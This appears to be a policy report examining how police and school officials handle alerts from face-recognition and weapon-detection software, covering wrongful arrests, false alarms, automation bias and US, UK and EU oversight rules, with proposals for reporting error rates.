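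The findings also depend on who takes part. Alahmadi and colleagues recruited through senior managers, some of whom asked to review the survey questions first, and most of the centres were in the UK. Nearly all of the US officers in the Stanford study specialized in crimes against children, so the researchers warn that they may have understated the difficulties of less experienced officers. Investigators who ask lawmakers for more resources have a reason to stress their workload, although anyone can check the number of tips against records.

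Hospitals can avoid some of these problems because prescribing software can record what doctors do with each warning. Doctors override many warnings about drug interactions, but an override is not necessarily a mistake. The doctor may know about the interaction and plan to monitor the patient, which makes the warning another benign trigger. The doctor also knows the patient, whereas a detective may know nothing about a suspect beyond the tip. Hospital override rates are therefore a poor guide to how many tips police wrongly set aside.

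A police team could estimate how many abusers it misses by fully investigating a random sample of the tips it would normally leave alone. This would take time away from stronger cases, and a small sample would give only a rough estimate. If none of 100 such tips led to an abuser, as many as 3% of all such tips could still do so, or 24 out of 800 uninvestigated tips.

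## Reported cases of wrongful arrests, armed stops and missed weapons

Lawsuits, police files and news investigations sometimes show how an alert led to an arrest and what each officer knew at the time. Many of the details come from people suing the police, and courts have not yet tested most of those claims.

### Christopher Gatlin

In December 2020, two men beat a security guard on a train platform near St. Louis and left him with a brain injury. In The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025), reporters traced how police came to arrest Christopher Gatlin, who had no apparent connection to the station:

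1. After months without a suspect, detective Matthew Shute uploaded a still from a blurry video to a program that searches more than 250,000 police photographs. A hood and a surgical mask hid much of the attacker's face. The program returned several people, and Shute chose to pursue Gatlin. The user manual called for high-quality images, and city policy told officers not to base any decision on a match alone. Shute could have stopped here.
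2. In August 2021, officers showed the guard photographs of six men. He said he remembered very little, put Gatlin's picture on the discard pile and pointed to another man. Then he said he wasn't sure. Detective Matthew Welle encouraged him to imagine both men in a stocking cap, and the guard chose Gatlin. Either detective could have accepted that the witness did not know, and so could a third officer who was there to keep the line-up impartial.
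3. Police filed a complaint within a week, with the guard's choice as their only evidence. They wrote that Gatlin "has been identified" and did not explain how. Anyone who read only the complaint would not have known that the case began with a face search.
4. Prosecutors received a police report that mentioned a body-camera video of the line-up. They could have watched it and dropped the case, but the prosecutor learned of the video only months after the arrest, when an officer mentioned it under questioning.
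5. Judge Brian May watched the video in February 2024 and immediately excluded the identification. Prosecutors dropped the charges the next month.

Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, partly because he had cut off an ankle monitor while on conditional release. When Gatlin's lawyer questioned him in court, Shute said these steps were not a reliable way to identify a suspect.

### Porcha Woodruff

In February 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant. According to her lawsuit, an analyst ran a face search on video from a petrol station and gave the detective Woodruff's name. The detective put a police photograph of her from eight years earlier into a line-up, and the victim picked her.

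According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, the video showed a woman who was not pregnant. The detective had the video but was using an old photograph of Woodruff. The officers who came to her door could see that she was pregnant, but they may never have watched the video. They could have called the detective before taking her away, and the detective could have checked her current appearance before seeking a warrant. Police held her for 11 hours, and prosecutors later dropped the case.

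### How a false match taints a line-up

A line-up tests a witness's memory only if an innocent suspect would not stand out. Face recognition makes this hard because it selects people who look like the person in the image. Gary Wells, a psychologist who studies eyewitness errors, told the Post that police may effectively "trick" a witness into picking the lookalike.

The other photographs in a line-up can make a mistaken identification more likely. Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026) quotes an argument from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represents several of the people arrested. The ACLU argues that police choose the other faces, called fillers, for their resemblance to the suspect, so an innocent suspect found by a face search may be the only person in the line-up who closely resembles the culprit.

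Suppose a witness picks a guilty suspect out of a line-up 60% of the time. If police found an innocent suspect through an ordinary tip, the witness might pick that person 10% of the time, so a pick multiplies the odds of guilt by 6. If the innocent suspect is a lookalike whom the witness would pick 50% of the time, a pick multiplies the odds by only 1.2. If the odds of guilt were 1 to 45 before the line-up, a pick would raise the chance of guilt to about 12% in the first case and less than 3% in the second, although a detective would see a positive identification in both.

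Yu and Wessler, in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*, report that at least seven of the 14 wrongful arrests on the ACLU's list followed tainted line-ups. A neutral officer can prevent the kind of steering that happened in Gatlin's case, but the suspect will still look like the culprit. A second witness may not help much either. Police in Jacksonville, Florida, suspected Jalil Richardson of selling a stolen car and showed a line-up to both the buyer and the buyer's brother. Richardson spent 86 days in jail, although he lived 400 miles away and time cards showed that he was at work.

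Officers who compare the photographs are judging the same resemblance that the facial recognition software detected. In Detroit's earlier case against Robert Williams, a trained examiner wrongly picked him out of hundreds of possible matches. She later described how well his facial hair and lips fitted those of the thief in the video.

### Matches that pass between agencies

Kimberlee Williams, who lived in Oklahoma and had never been to Maryland, spent six months in jail over bank fraud there. According to Yu and Wessler, a bank investigator sent a picture of the suspect to an email list of police and private investigators, and someone on the list ran a face search and replied with Williams's name. The bank investigator told police in one county that face recognition software had identified her, but didn't say who had run the search or how. Police in two other counties learned only that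 the suspect had been "recognized" as Williams, who was already a suspect in the first county's case. Each message made the evidence sound stronger, although the only new evidence was the detectives' own comparisons of the photographs.

Something similar happened to Angela Lipps, a Tennessee woman whom police in Fargo, North Dakota, suspected of bank fraud. According to Gulf News' *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million*, police in neighbouring West Fargo had run a facial-recognition search on a photograph from a fake identity card. Fargo's police chief at the time said his detectives wrongly assumed that West Fargo had also searched with surveillance pictures of the thief. The photograph on a fake card may not show the person carrying it, so even a correct match would not have shown that Lipps was in the bank.

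West Fargo police had the same match but declined to seek charges because nothing corroborated it, according to Lipps' complaint, as reported in Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*. The complaint also mentions a tattoo on Lipps' neck that the woman in the footage did not have. Bank records later supported her account of being in Tennessee. She was in custody for nearly six months, though part of that time also involved probation violations in an unrelated matter.

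### The Washington Post inquiry

To find out how often police arrest people on a face match alone, the Post identified 75 US police departments that use face recognition. Of these, 40 shared records of cases that led to arrests. The records of 17 were too vague to show whether officers had looked for other evidence. Of the remaining 23, 15 had arrested people without any independent evidence linking them to the crime, in most cases against their own policies.

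That is 65% of the departments with usable records, but 20% of all 75. If all the departments with vague or missing records had done the same, the share of the 75 would be 89%. These percentages count departments that did this at least once, so they don't show what share of arrests involved it.

An arrest made without independent evidence can still be of the right person. Police in Florence, Kentucky, made four such arrests, and one of the four people pleaded guilty to theft. Florence police also arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud in 2024, but prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he was not at the bank at the time. A federal judge refused in November to dismiss his lawsuit against the detective, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026).

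The Post also examined eight known wrongful arrests. According to *Facial recognition systems are flawed and biased* (Lazzaro, 2025), police did not check alibis in six cases, failed to collect key evidence in five, ignored the suspect's physical characteristics in three and ignored contradictory evidence in two. In the case of Nijeer Parks in New Jersey, DNA and fingerprints from the scene pointed to someone else.

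### How many wrongful arrests

Published totals of US wrongful arrests after face searches range from eight to 16:

| Source | Date | Total |
|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post | January 2025 | At least 8 |
| Federation of American Scientists | March 2026 | At least 9 |
| Yu and Wessler (ACLU) | April 2026 | 14 |
| ACLU, cited by Reason | June 2026 | At least 15 |
| Clare Garvie, cited by Attack of the Fanboy | September 2026 | At least 16 |

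The ACLU counts only false matches, so it leaves out Jason Vernau, whom the Post includes. Miami police arrested Vernau after the software correctly identified him in a bank's video, but the bank had sent them the wrong clip. It showed him cashing a legitimate cheque.

The Post's and the ACLU's lists share seven people. Of the other seven on the ACLU's list, police arrested four before the Post published its article and three afterwards, so more than half of the increase comes from older cases that were not yet public. Kimberlee Williams' case became public almost five years after her arrest. The Federation's lower figure probably comes from an older list. Richardson's case brought the ACLU's total to 15. Garvie, a lawyer who studies police use of face recognition, gives the highest total, but her count may include Vernau or Osorio. "At least 16" is therefore the safest figure for late 2026.

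These totals cannot be turned into an error rate. The Federation reports that New York police made 2,878 arrests resulting from face recognition in five years, but nobody knows how many of those people were innocent. Most departments don't have to report their searches, and defendants may never learn that police ran one. The known cases are also mostly ones where the suspect could prove their innocence, for example by showing that they were in another state.

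For the same reason, the cases are weak evidence about race. Seven of the eight people in the Post's cases were Black. Software that is less accurate for Black faces could explain this, but so could databases that contain a disproportionate number of Black people, or how police use the matches.

In a Western Australian trial, police scanned more than 905,000 faces in public and received 209 alerts, eight of them incorrect, according to Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*. The police published an error rate of 0.0009%, which is false alerts as a share of all scans. An officer deciding whether to stop someone needs to know the share of alerts that are false, which was 3.8%. Checking live camera footage against a watchlist is a different task from searching for an unknown suspect, so the 3.8% figure doesn't apply to the US cases.

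### British cases

In January 2026, police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer, at his home in Southampton for a burglary 100 miles away in Milton Keynes. Eastern Eye's *UK police wrongly arrest Asian man in Southampton after facial recognition error* reports that Choudhury, who has a beard, said the burglar in the video had no beard, had lighter skin and looked about ten years younger. Choudhury offered evidence of work meetings in Southampton on the day of the burglary, but police still held him for nearly ten hours.

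Thames Valley Police apologized for the distress but defended the arrest. In a statement quoted in Attack of the Fanboy's *AI facial recognition technology wrongly targets innocent citizen*, the force said that officers had relied on their "own visual assessment" and that the technology "did not determine the arrest". But the officers made that assessment after the software had reported a match. A "same" label swayed volunteers in Howard and colleagues' study, and a reported match may likewise sway officers who sincerely believe that they decided independently.

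Big Brother Watch, a campaign group, mentions another British case, in which a roofer from Harlesden in London ended up in court. The police inspectorate, HMICFRS, inspected how forces search stored photographs and found that in a small number of cases officers "relied too heavily" on the results, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026).

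British police make more than 300,000 retrospective facial recognition searches a year, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*. The same article describes a government survey of 779 users of the national police database. About a third wrongly believed that a match meets the legal standard for identification evidence, or were unsure whether it does. Only 13% of eligible users took part, so the true share could be higher or lower, but the survey suggests that the misunderstanding is common.

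### Mobile Fortify

US immigration officers use a phone app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people and search government databases for their faces. In January 2026, the news site 404 Media reported testimony by a Customs and Border Protection official about a woman officers had detained in Oregon. They scanned her face twice, and the app returned two different names, both wrong. The mismatch made it obvious that the app had made an error, which a single scan would not have revealed.

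Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said in 2025 that Immigration and Customs Enforcement treats a match as "definitive" and lets officers disregard a birth certificate that conflicts with it. If he is right, the agency permits what detectives in the other cases did in violation of their own policies. He was reporting what officials told the committee, so his account doesn't show how officers behave on the street.

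The Department of Homeland Security has defended the app as lawful, saying that it uses a deliberately high matching threshold and searches only limited immigration records. This defence includes no error rate and leaves unclear what an officer should believe when a document and the app disagree.

### A cancelled alert in Baltimore County

On 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, then 16, was waiting with three friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. He was holding a bag of crisps. The school system uses Omnilert software to search video from its 9,500 cameras for guns, and the software flagged him.

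The timeline combines the school system's account, published by The Baltimore Banner, with allegations from the students' lawsuit, reported in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police*:

| Time | Event | Information at hand | Who could have stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 7:04 pm | Omnilert's reviewers approve the alert | The image and a confidence rating of 90% | The reviewers |
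| 7:04 | The alert goes to school staff and police | The image | Anyone whose job was to check it |
| 7:05 to 7:06 | School safety staff cancel the alert | The image, in which they recognize a bag of crisps | They did |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer | The image and an automatic cancellation notice | The principal |
| 7:17 to 7:21 | The school's officer passes on the report, and police send cars | The image, forwarded by the principal | The school's officer |
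| 7:23 | Police arrive, and many officers draw their guns | A report of a suspicious person with a weapon, and allegedly the image | The officers on the scene |

Reviewers had cancelled the alert about 17 minutes before police arrived, according to the school system's timeline, the principal's letter to parents and the lawsuit. A spokesperson first said that the principal did not know about the cancellation, but the students' lawyer says she overrode it. Police handcuffed and searched all four students and found no gun.

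According to The Baltimore Banner's *IG says no bias found*, a state inspector general found that the software had sent thousands of alerts since 2023, of which fewer than 1% required a call to police. The principal had good reason to expect a false alarm but reported it anyway, so the case fits neither a cry-wolf effect nor simple trust in a machine. Reporting the alert might have been sensible before it was cancelled, because a gun in a school could kill people. By the time of the cancellation, however, trained staff had looked at the image and found no gun, yet the original alert could still be opened and passed on.

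The report also lost information before it reached the police. Safety staff had seen a picture of a boy with a bag of crisps, but the police went looking for a suspicious person with a weapon. The students allege that the officers had the picture and did not look at it before drawing their guns. The brief description hid how doubtful the evidence was, as the phrase "has been identified" did in Gatlin's case.

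Omnilert apologized in a statement to WMAR-2 News, quoted in *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*, and said that "a canceled alert must stay canceled". It also said that it sends anything that could be a firearm for review because missing a real gun is the worst outcome. The students' lawyer claims that the county gets 12 false positives a day. With 9,500 cameras, that would be about one per camera every two years, but reviewers would still have to reject a dozen images a day without missing a real gun.

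### A missed gun in Nashville

In January 2025, a 17-year-old student shot and killed another student and then himself at Antioch High School in Nashville. The school also used Omnilert's software, which gave no alert before the shooting. The district's spokesperson said the gunman was too far from the cameras for an accurate reading. The system raised an alarm later, when armed police arrived.

A lower alert threshold would have produced more false alarms like the one over crisps in Baltimore County, but it could not have found the gun in Nashville, because the cameras did not show it clearly. More cameras might have helped there.

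The software in Nashville issued no alert, so no one there misjudged one. To show that the software had made people less vigilant, investigators would have to find out whether staff watched the school less closely after the district installed it. This miss became known because the student fired the gun, and if he had taken it home again, there would probably be no record of it.

### Automation bias or poor police work

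Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn't with the biometrics* argues that police usually make the mistake, not the software. Vernau's case supports this, since the match was correct and checking the time of his transaction would have cleared him. West Fargo's decision shows that police can wait for evidence even when a match looks convincing. Mistaken eyewitnesses are also an old problem, and have played a part in 986 US exonerations since 1989, more than a quarter of the total. In Gatlin's case, Judge May thought the detective had been "over zealous" to solve the crime, which is a different fault from trusting a computer too much.

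But poor police work does not explain how detectives in Maryland came to suspect a woman in Oklahoma, whom they would probably never have heard of without the software. A search of millions of faces can find a stranger anywhere in the country who looks like the culprit, and that resemblance then persuades witnesses and officers. Some officers also gave the results too much weight. The Post found one police report that called an uncorroborated result a "100% match".

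Police overlooked clear physical differences between suspects and the men they arrested. Michael Oliver, arrested in Detroit, had tattoos covering his arms. Trevis Williams, arrested in New York, was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect. Errors this obvious suggest that officers had stopped checking the software's answer, not just that they gave it too much weight. However, obvious errors are also the easiest to prove, so they are more likely to become public than the wrongful arrest of someone who is the suspect's height and has no alibi.

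A detective who is sure of a match has less reason to check an alibi, so automation bias may cause poor police work. Researchers could measure this effect by comparing how often the same detectives seek other evidence after a face match and after an equally reliable tip from a caller. If they rarely do so in either case, and at the same rate, the software did not make them careless.

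## What current rules require of human reviewers

Officials in the United States and Europe usually leave the decision on an alert to a person, but few of their rules state how accurate that person must be. A rule can govern the detector, the reviewer, the action that follows an alert, or the records an agency keeps. The St. Louis policy against acting on a face match alone governed action, but it did not protect Christopher Gatlin because police treated a tainted line-up as additional evidence.

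### What the US federal rules cover

The broadest US rule is memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets policy for federal agencies, issued it on 3 April 2025 to replace an earlier memorandum, M-24-10. M-25-21 binds the Departments of Homeland Security and Justice, among others, but not local police.

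The main duties in OMB's guidance apply only to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. OMB presumes that several law enforcement uses are high-impact, including identifying suspects, matching faces or fingerprints, and detecting weapons. An agency official can rebut the presumption in writing.

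OMB states that AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight, so having an officer approve each result does not exempt a system. But an agency can argue that the output only supports the officer's decision and is not a principal basis for it, as the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) often has. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) reports that in January 2026 DHS listed 51 active uses as high-impact, 108 as not high-impact, and 46 as presumed high-impact but determined not to be. For most of those 46, DHS said the AI played a supporting role. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) reports that DHS classified 35 of its law enforcement uses as high-impact.

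One of the 46 is ELITE, a tool that helps immigration officers extract information from criminal records and warrants. DHS says the tool's outputs are limited to standardized addresses and are not a principal basis for any significant decision. A wrong address could still send officers to the wrong home.

In face recognition, it is hard to tell whether software supported a decision or was a principal basis for it. Howard and colleagues' volunteers judged the faces for themselves, yet they were more likely to see a match when the faces were labeled "same". An officer may sincerely say that the software only assisted, and an agency that relies on such statements could exempt a system that changes many decisions.

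M-25-21 also excludes AI in national security systems, and its duties for high-impact AI do not apply to intelligence agencies. It does not cover software that follows only rules written by people. A simple ground sensor or an explosives detector that applies fixed density limits may therefore not be covered, although its false alarms can affect officers as much as those from a machine-learning system.

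### Rules for the detector

Before using high-impact AI, agencies must test it in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes. If they lack access to the software's code or data, they can query the service and observe the results, or give test data to the vendor. OMB sets no minimum hit rate or maximum false alarm rate. It also does not require agencies to test the detector together with the people who will use it, which the National Research Council recommended for airport security in 1999.

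After deployment, agencies must monitor the system for changes in performance or in how people use it. Monitoring could reveal that a detector produces far more false alarms in the field than in the laboratory. It could also reveal misses, but only if the agency checks for them. OMB's definition of risk includes cases in which AI "silently declines to take an action", which would cover a weapon detector that fails to alert officers to a weapon.

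The UK Home Office has guidance on live face recognition at places such as transport hubs for Immigration Enforcement, the branch that looks for people who have broken immigration law. According to Biometric Update's *UK sets rules for live facial recognition in immigration enforcement*, the system should generally produce no more than about one false alert per 1,000 comparisons (0.1%).

Most alerts can be wrong even within that 0.1% limit. In the Western Australian trial, police scanned about 905,000 faces and received eight false alerts. If each scan counts as one comparison, a rate of 0.1% would have produced about 905 false alerts. With the same 201 correct alerts, 18% of alerts would have been correct instead of 96%. Officers would have approached more than four wrong people for every right one, unless they rejected the false alerts themselves.

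### Rules for the reviewer

OMB requires "sufficient and periodic training, assessment, and oversight" for people who operate high-impact AI. The training must be specific to the system, but the agency decides how often to provide it. The clause does not require operators to learn how often alerts are correct or to practise on cases the system gets wrong. An agency could comply with an annual slide presentation or with months of supervised face matching.

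Agencies must also ensure human oversight "suitable" for the use. Where practicable, they must have a fail-safe that reduces the risk of significant harm. OMB accepts that human approval is not always possible, for example when a safety mechanism must act immediately.

In 2023, GAO reported that seven law enforcement agencies in Homeland Security and Justice had started using outside face recognition services without requiring staff to be trained in face recognition. By April of that year, two of the seven required it. M-25-21 should add the missing requirement, but GAO's finding doesn't show whether training improves staff's judgments.

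DHS set a more specific rule for face recognition in Directive 026-11, issued in September 2023. It required human examiners to review possible matches before officers acted on them, according to Biometric Update's *ICE’s expanding use of FRT on minors collides with DHS policy*. The directive may no longer be in force. It disappeared from the department's website soon after 14 February 2025, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS removes directive on face-recognition and face-capture technologies from website*. DHS later could not tell the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, whether the directive was still official policy. Illinois and Chicago allege in a lawsuit that DHS had rescinded it by 14 February.

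The directive's status matters when officers use Mobile Fortify on the street. If they act as soon as a name appears, no separate examiner has reviewed the match. Biometric Update argues that the scan can then serve in practice as confirmation of identity, even if no arrest follows.

DHS's general AI policy, Directive 139-08, still requires human oversight, but the department narrowed the requirement in September 2026. The January 2025 version required oversight of AI that affected safety or rights, and of AI used for significant or final decisions. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that the revised version requires it only for high-impact AI. A finding that a system is not high-impact now removes the department's oversight requirement as well as OMB's. Unlike M-25-21, the directive also covers the department's intelligence units and national security systems.

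Article 14 of the EU's AI Act names automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Developers must design high-risk systems so that the people who oversee them can stay aware of this tendency and can disregard or reverse the output. But awareness may not be enough. In the Kent experiments, students who tried to ignore the computer's labels still did worse when the labels were wrong.

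Article 14 sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which includes searching for faces in video of a crowd. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Police, migration, border and asylum authorities are exempt only if EU or national law treats the requirement as disproportionate. The exemption is therefore available to agencies whose errors can lead to arrest or detention.

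Requiring a second reviewer to agree can prevent many false positives, but it also means missing more true matches. In Howard and colleagues' study, volunteers who saw no label wrongly accepted 19% of non-matching face pairs and correctly accepted 70% of matching pairs. Two such people judging independently would both accept about 4% of the non-matching pairs but only 49% of the matching ones. In practice, two people often find the same faces difficult, so the reduction in false positives would be smaller. It would shrink further if the second person knew the first person's answer, because the volunteers followed labels from people about as much as labels from computers.

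These duties do not apply yet. The EU has postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

Under EU aviation security rules, a screener should normally review an uninterrupted stream of images for no more than 20 minutes and then spend at least ten minutes away from them. Buser's results suggest that the 20-minute limit is cautious, except when images arrive quickly. The rules also allow threat image projection to count towards screeners' regular training.

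### Rules for the action taken

Many rules forbid officers to act on a computer's output alone. The January 2025 version of Directive 139-08 barred DHS staff from using AI as the sole basis for law enforcement, civil enforcement or the denial of government benefits, according to FedScoop's *New DHS AI directive sets prohibited uses, expands acquisition governance*. The 2026 revision keeps this ban. The older face recognition directive, as quoted by HSToday, had a similar ban that applied even when officers used a match as an investigative lead.

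In EPIC's *Coalition Letter on ICE Mobile Fortify FRT* (2025), privacy and civil liberties groups make much the same claim as Bennie Thompson, that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) apparently lets agents treat a match as definitive. An arrest on that basis would be hard to reconcile with the ban.

The 2026 revision also allows the department's chief AI officer to waive any requirement of Directive 139-08, including its bans on certain uses. The officer must consult other officials and document the reasons, and cannot waive laws, regulations or government-wide policy. In FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology objects that a waiver needs no independent privacy review, no notice to Congress or the public, and no end date. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center doubts that the reference to government-wide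 policy will constrain the officer much, because a capable official could explain away any conflict with it.

OMB's waivers have stricter conditions. An agency's chief AI officer may waive one of the minimum practices only after finding that following it would increase overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must tell OMB within 30 days and recertify the waiver every year, and the agency must normally publish a summary. But the ban on relying on AI alone is not among OMB's minimum practices, so these conditions would probably not apply if DHS waived it. Whatever the directive allowed, the US Constitution would still require probable cause for an arrest.

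Some states limit by law how police can use face matches. Washington bars police from using a match as the sole basis for probable cause. Maryland requires additional, independently obtained evidence, which is a better safeguard. A rule against sole reliance requires a second piece of evidence but doesn't specify how strong it must be or where it must come from, so a tainted line-up could satisfy it.

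Detroit's 2024 settlement with Robert Williams, whom police had wrongly arrested after a facial recognition search, bars police there from arresting someone based on a match alone, or on a match followed directly by a photo line-up. Officers need independent evidence before they show the suspect's picture to a witness. The settlement also requires training and an audit of earlier cases in which a facial recognition search led to an arrest warrant. Detroit police have since run fewer searches, which reduces the opportunities for a false match but does not show whether officers check the remaining matches more carefully.

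A memorandum from ICE (2021) also barred the agency's investigators from using outside face recognition services to watch the general public or search live video. It allowed them to submit photographs only to services that the agency had reviewed and approved.

### Rules for the record

Federal agencies must publish a list of their AI uses every year and report each high-impact use individually, according to OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026). For each high-impact use, they must also keep an impact assessment that states the system's purpose, expected benefits, data and possible harms. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and an official signs to accept the risk.

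The January 2026 list showed that officers had been using Mobile Fortify since May 2025, although ICE had not finished its impact assessment or its monitoring plans. ICE had also not established a fail-safe or a way for people to appeal, FedScoop reported. None of this violated M-25-21 at the time, because agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply. After that date, they had to stop using any high-impact system that lacked the minimum practices, unless it had a waiver or qualified as a pilot.

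DHS did not publish its update until July. The update filled in most of the missing information on high-impact systems, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). DHS may have had the safeguards in place by April and reported them late, or officers may have used some systems without them for up to three months.

Some entries became less informative. Customs and Border Protection stopped classifying a mobile identity tool for travellers as high-impact, gave no reason, and deleted its earlier answers about risk management. ICE reclassified a licence plate reader as a pilot, although DHS said it had been operational since September 2025. ICE also removed the tool's safeguard entries, all of which had read "in-progress". Pilots are exempt from the minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI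 officer certifies them. Reclassifying an operational system as a pilot could therefore allow it to avoid the April deadline, but the list does not show whether that was ICE's reason.

Waivers seem to be less common. FedScoop reports that most agencies do not mention any, and that the Energy Department is one of the few with a waiver in use, for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory.

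People affected by an AI-enabled decision must have access to prompt human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate". DHS reported that an appeal process was not applicable to Answer Engine, a TSA screening tool it had reclassified as high-impact. Bowman disagreed, telling FedScoop that the tool's output could lead to someone being detained or prevented from travelling.

OMB's minimum practices do not require agencies to publish how many alerts were false, how many true alerts officers dismissed, or how many threats the system missed. An agency could publish a complete list and still leave outsiders unable to calculate a positive predictive value (PPV).

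Privacy rules can make misses harder to count. UK Immigration Enforcement must automatically and permanently delete the images of people who do not trigger an alert. This protects passers-by, but it also prevents anyone from later searching those images for wanted people the system missed. The agency could still measure misses by having volunteers on a test watchlist walk past the cameras.

### Which errors the rules address

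| Provision | Governs | Effect on false positives | Effect on false negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMB testing and monitoring | Detector | Can reveal them | Can reveal them if tests include known targets |
| UK limit on false alerts | Detector | Limits them | None, or more misses if staff raise the threshold |
| OMB operator training | Reviewer | Depends on content | Depends on content |
| AI Act, awareness of automation bias | Reviewer | May help people reject wrong matches | May help people question silence |
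| AI Act, two-person verification | Reviewer | Fewer | More true matches rejected |
| EU limits on screening time | Reviewer | Little | Meant to reduce them |
| Bans on relying on AI alone | Action | Fewer wrongful arrests | None |
| Appeals | Action | Can correct them | None |
| Lists of AI uses | Record | Indirect | Indirect |

The rules for face recognition mostly address false positives, while the rules for airport screeners mostly address misses. Each set of rules focuses on the error that does more harm in that setting. Appeals do little about misses, because the person who benefits from a miss has no reason to appeal.

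No provision in the table limits how many alerts one person must handle. The EU's aviation rule limits time at the screen, but a screener may face a few alarms or dozens in 20 minutes. Workload was one of the clearest reasons why the students Manzey and colleagues studied stopped checking alarms, and why most southwest border alerts went unexplained.

### The case against relying on human oversight

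In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms and argued that such rules can do more harm than good. In his view, people are generally unable to do what the policies expect, such as spotting an algorithm's mistakes. He argues that the policies still reassure the public that someone is in control, which makes it easier for agencies to adopt faulty tools and for vendors and officials to avoid blame.

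Face-matching experiments support much of the first step, since Carragher and Hancock's volunteers did worse than the accurate algorithms whose results they reviewed.

Still, people sometimes stop an error. Police in West Fargo did not act on the match to Angela Lipps, and safety staff in Baltimore County cancelled the alert over a bag of crisps. Trained facial examiners also outperformed passport officers in White and colleagues' test. Green's first claim is therefore too broad if it means nobody can oversee these systems, but it is much stronger as an objection to a rule that requires oversight without specifying the reviewer's skill, time or evidence.

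The second step is harder to test, because it depends on what agencies would have done without the rules. Thames Valley Police defended the arrest of Alvi Choudhury by saying that officers had made their own visual assessment, which is the kind of defence Green warns about. Mobile Fortify fits his argument less well. ICE used the app for months before it had a fail-safe or an appeal process, so its adoption did not depend on completed oversight, though the promise of later safeguards may have made the app easier to defend.

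The legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price point out in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that a person may be kept in a process to take responsibility, to treat the subject with dignity or to slow the process down, as well as to correct errors. A traveller rejected by an automated gate may reasonably want to explain herself to an officer, even if the officer compares faces no better than the software. But this does not justify counting the officer as a safeguard against false matches. To count the officer as one, an agency would have to show that the officer catches them.

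Green proposes that agencies justify using an algorithm at all, provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, and obtain approval after public review. M-25-21 requires some of this. Agencies must assess a high-impact system, have a colleague outside the development team review it, and stop using it if they cannot meet the minimum practices. However, the reviewer works for the same agency, and the public has no vote on the decision. An agency can also satisfy the human oversight requirement without measuring whether its officers catch the system's mistakes.

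## What regulators should require

Auditors, researchers and civil liberties groups have proposed rules that go further than the current ones. Most of these proposals would require agencies either to measure how well officers handle alerts or to change how officers work. A regulator could adopt each proposal separately, but some conflict with others.

### Report predictive values from the field

*Facial recognition* (2019), a post on the statistics blog StatsChat, reports that live face recognition software in UK police trials matched 42 passers-by to people on watchlists. Eight matches were correct, 16 were visibly wrong from the pictures, and 14 proved wrong when police checked the person's identity. Police could not find the other four people. The share of matches that were correct (the positive predictive value, or PPV) was between 19% and 29%. Police preferred to cite an error rate of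 about one in 1,000, probably by dividing the number of errors by the number of people the cameras had scanned.

Requiring agencies to report both the PPV and the NPV from their daily work would prevent them from publishing only the more flattering figure. The New York City Comptroller asked the city's police to publish the share of gunshot alerts that officers confirm, the number of missed shootings, and the staff time spent on unconfirmed alerts. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that agencies publish how many face searches they run, how often matches lead to arrests, and how often matches identify the wrong person.

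Test scores can't replace these figures. The ACLU of Missouri imagines a rule that police may use only software with a true positive rate above 98%. Software that lists 100 candidates per search could pass even though at least 99 of the faces on every list were wrong, because testers count a search as a success if the right face appears anywhere on the list. Tech Policy Press' *Why We Shouldn’t Trust Facial Recognition’s Glowing Test Scores* adds that software that works well in an airport may do worse on a rainy street.

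New York police object that an unconfirmed alert may still be correct, and that outsiders could misread figures that change as investigations continue. The New York City Comptroller's *NYPD’s ShotSpotter Gunshot Detection System Overwhelmingly Sends Officers to Locations* quotes another argument, that officers who respond to an alert deter crime by being there. A data analytics firm backs SoundThinking's figure of 97% accuracy, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

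The first objection is correct, but it is a reason to publish more detail. A police force could report confirmed, disproved and unresolved alerts separately, and update the figures after a few months. This would take some work. New York's police kept officers' arrival times in one database and case closing times in another, so the auditors had to match the records by hand.

Regulators should also require a hit rate alongside any reported NPV. In the million-bag example, the NPV was above 99.9999% even though the detector missed one threat in five.

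### Test officers and machines together

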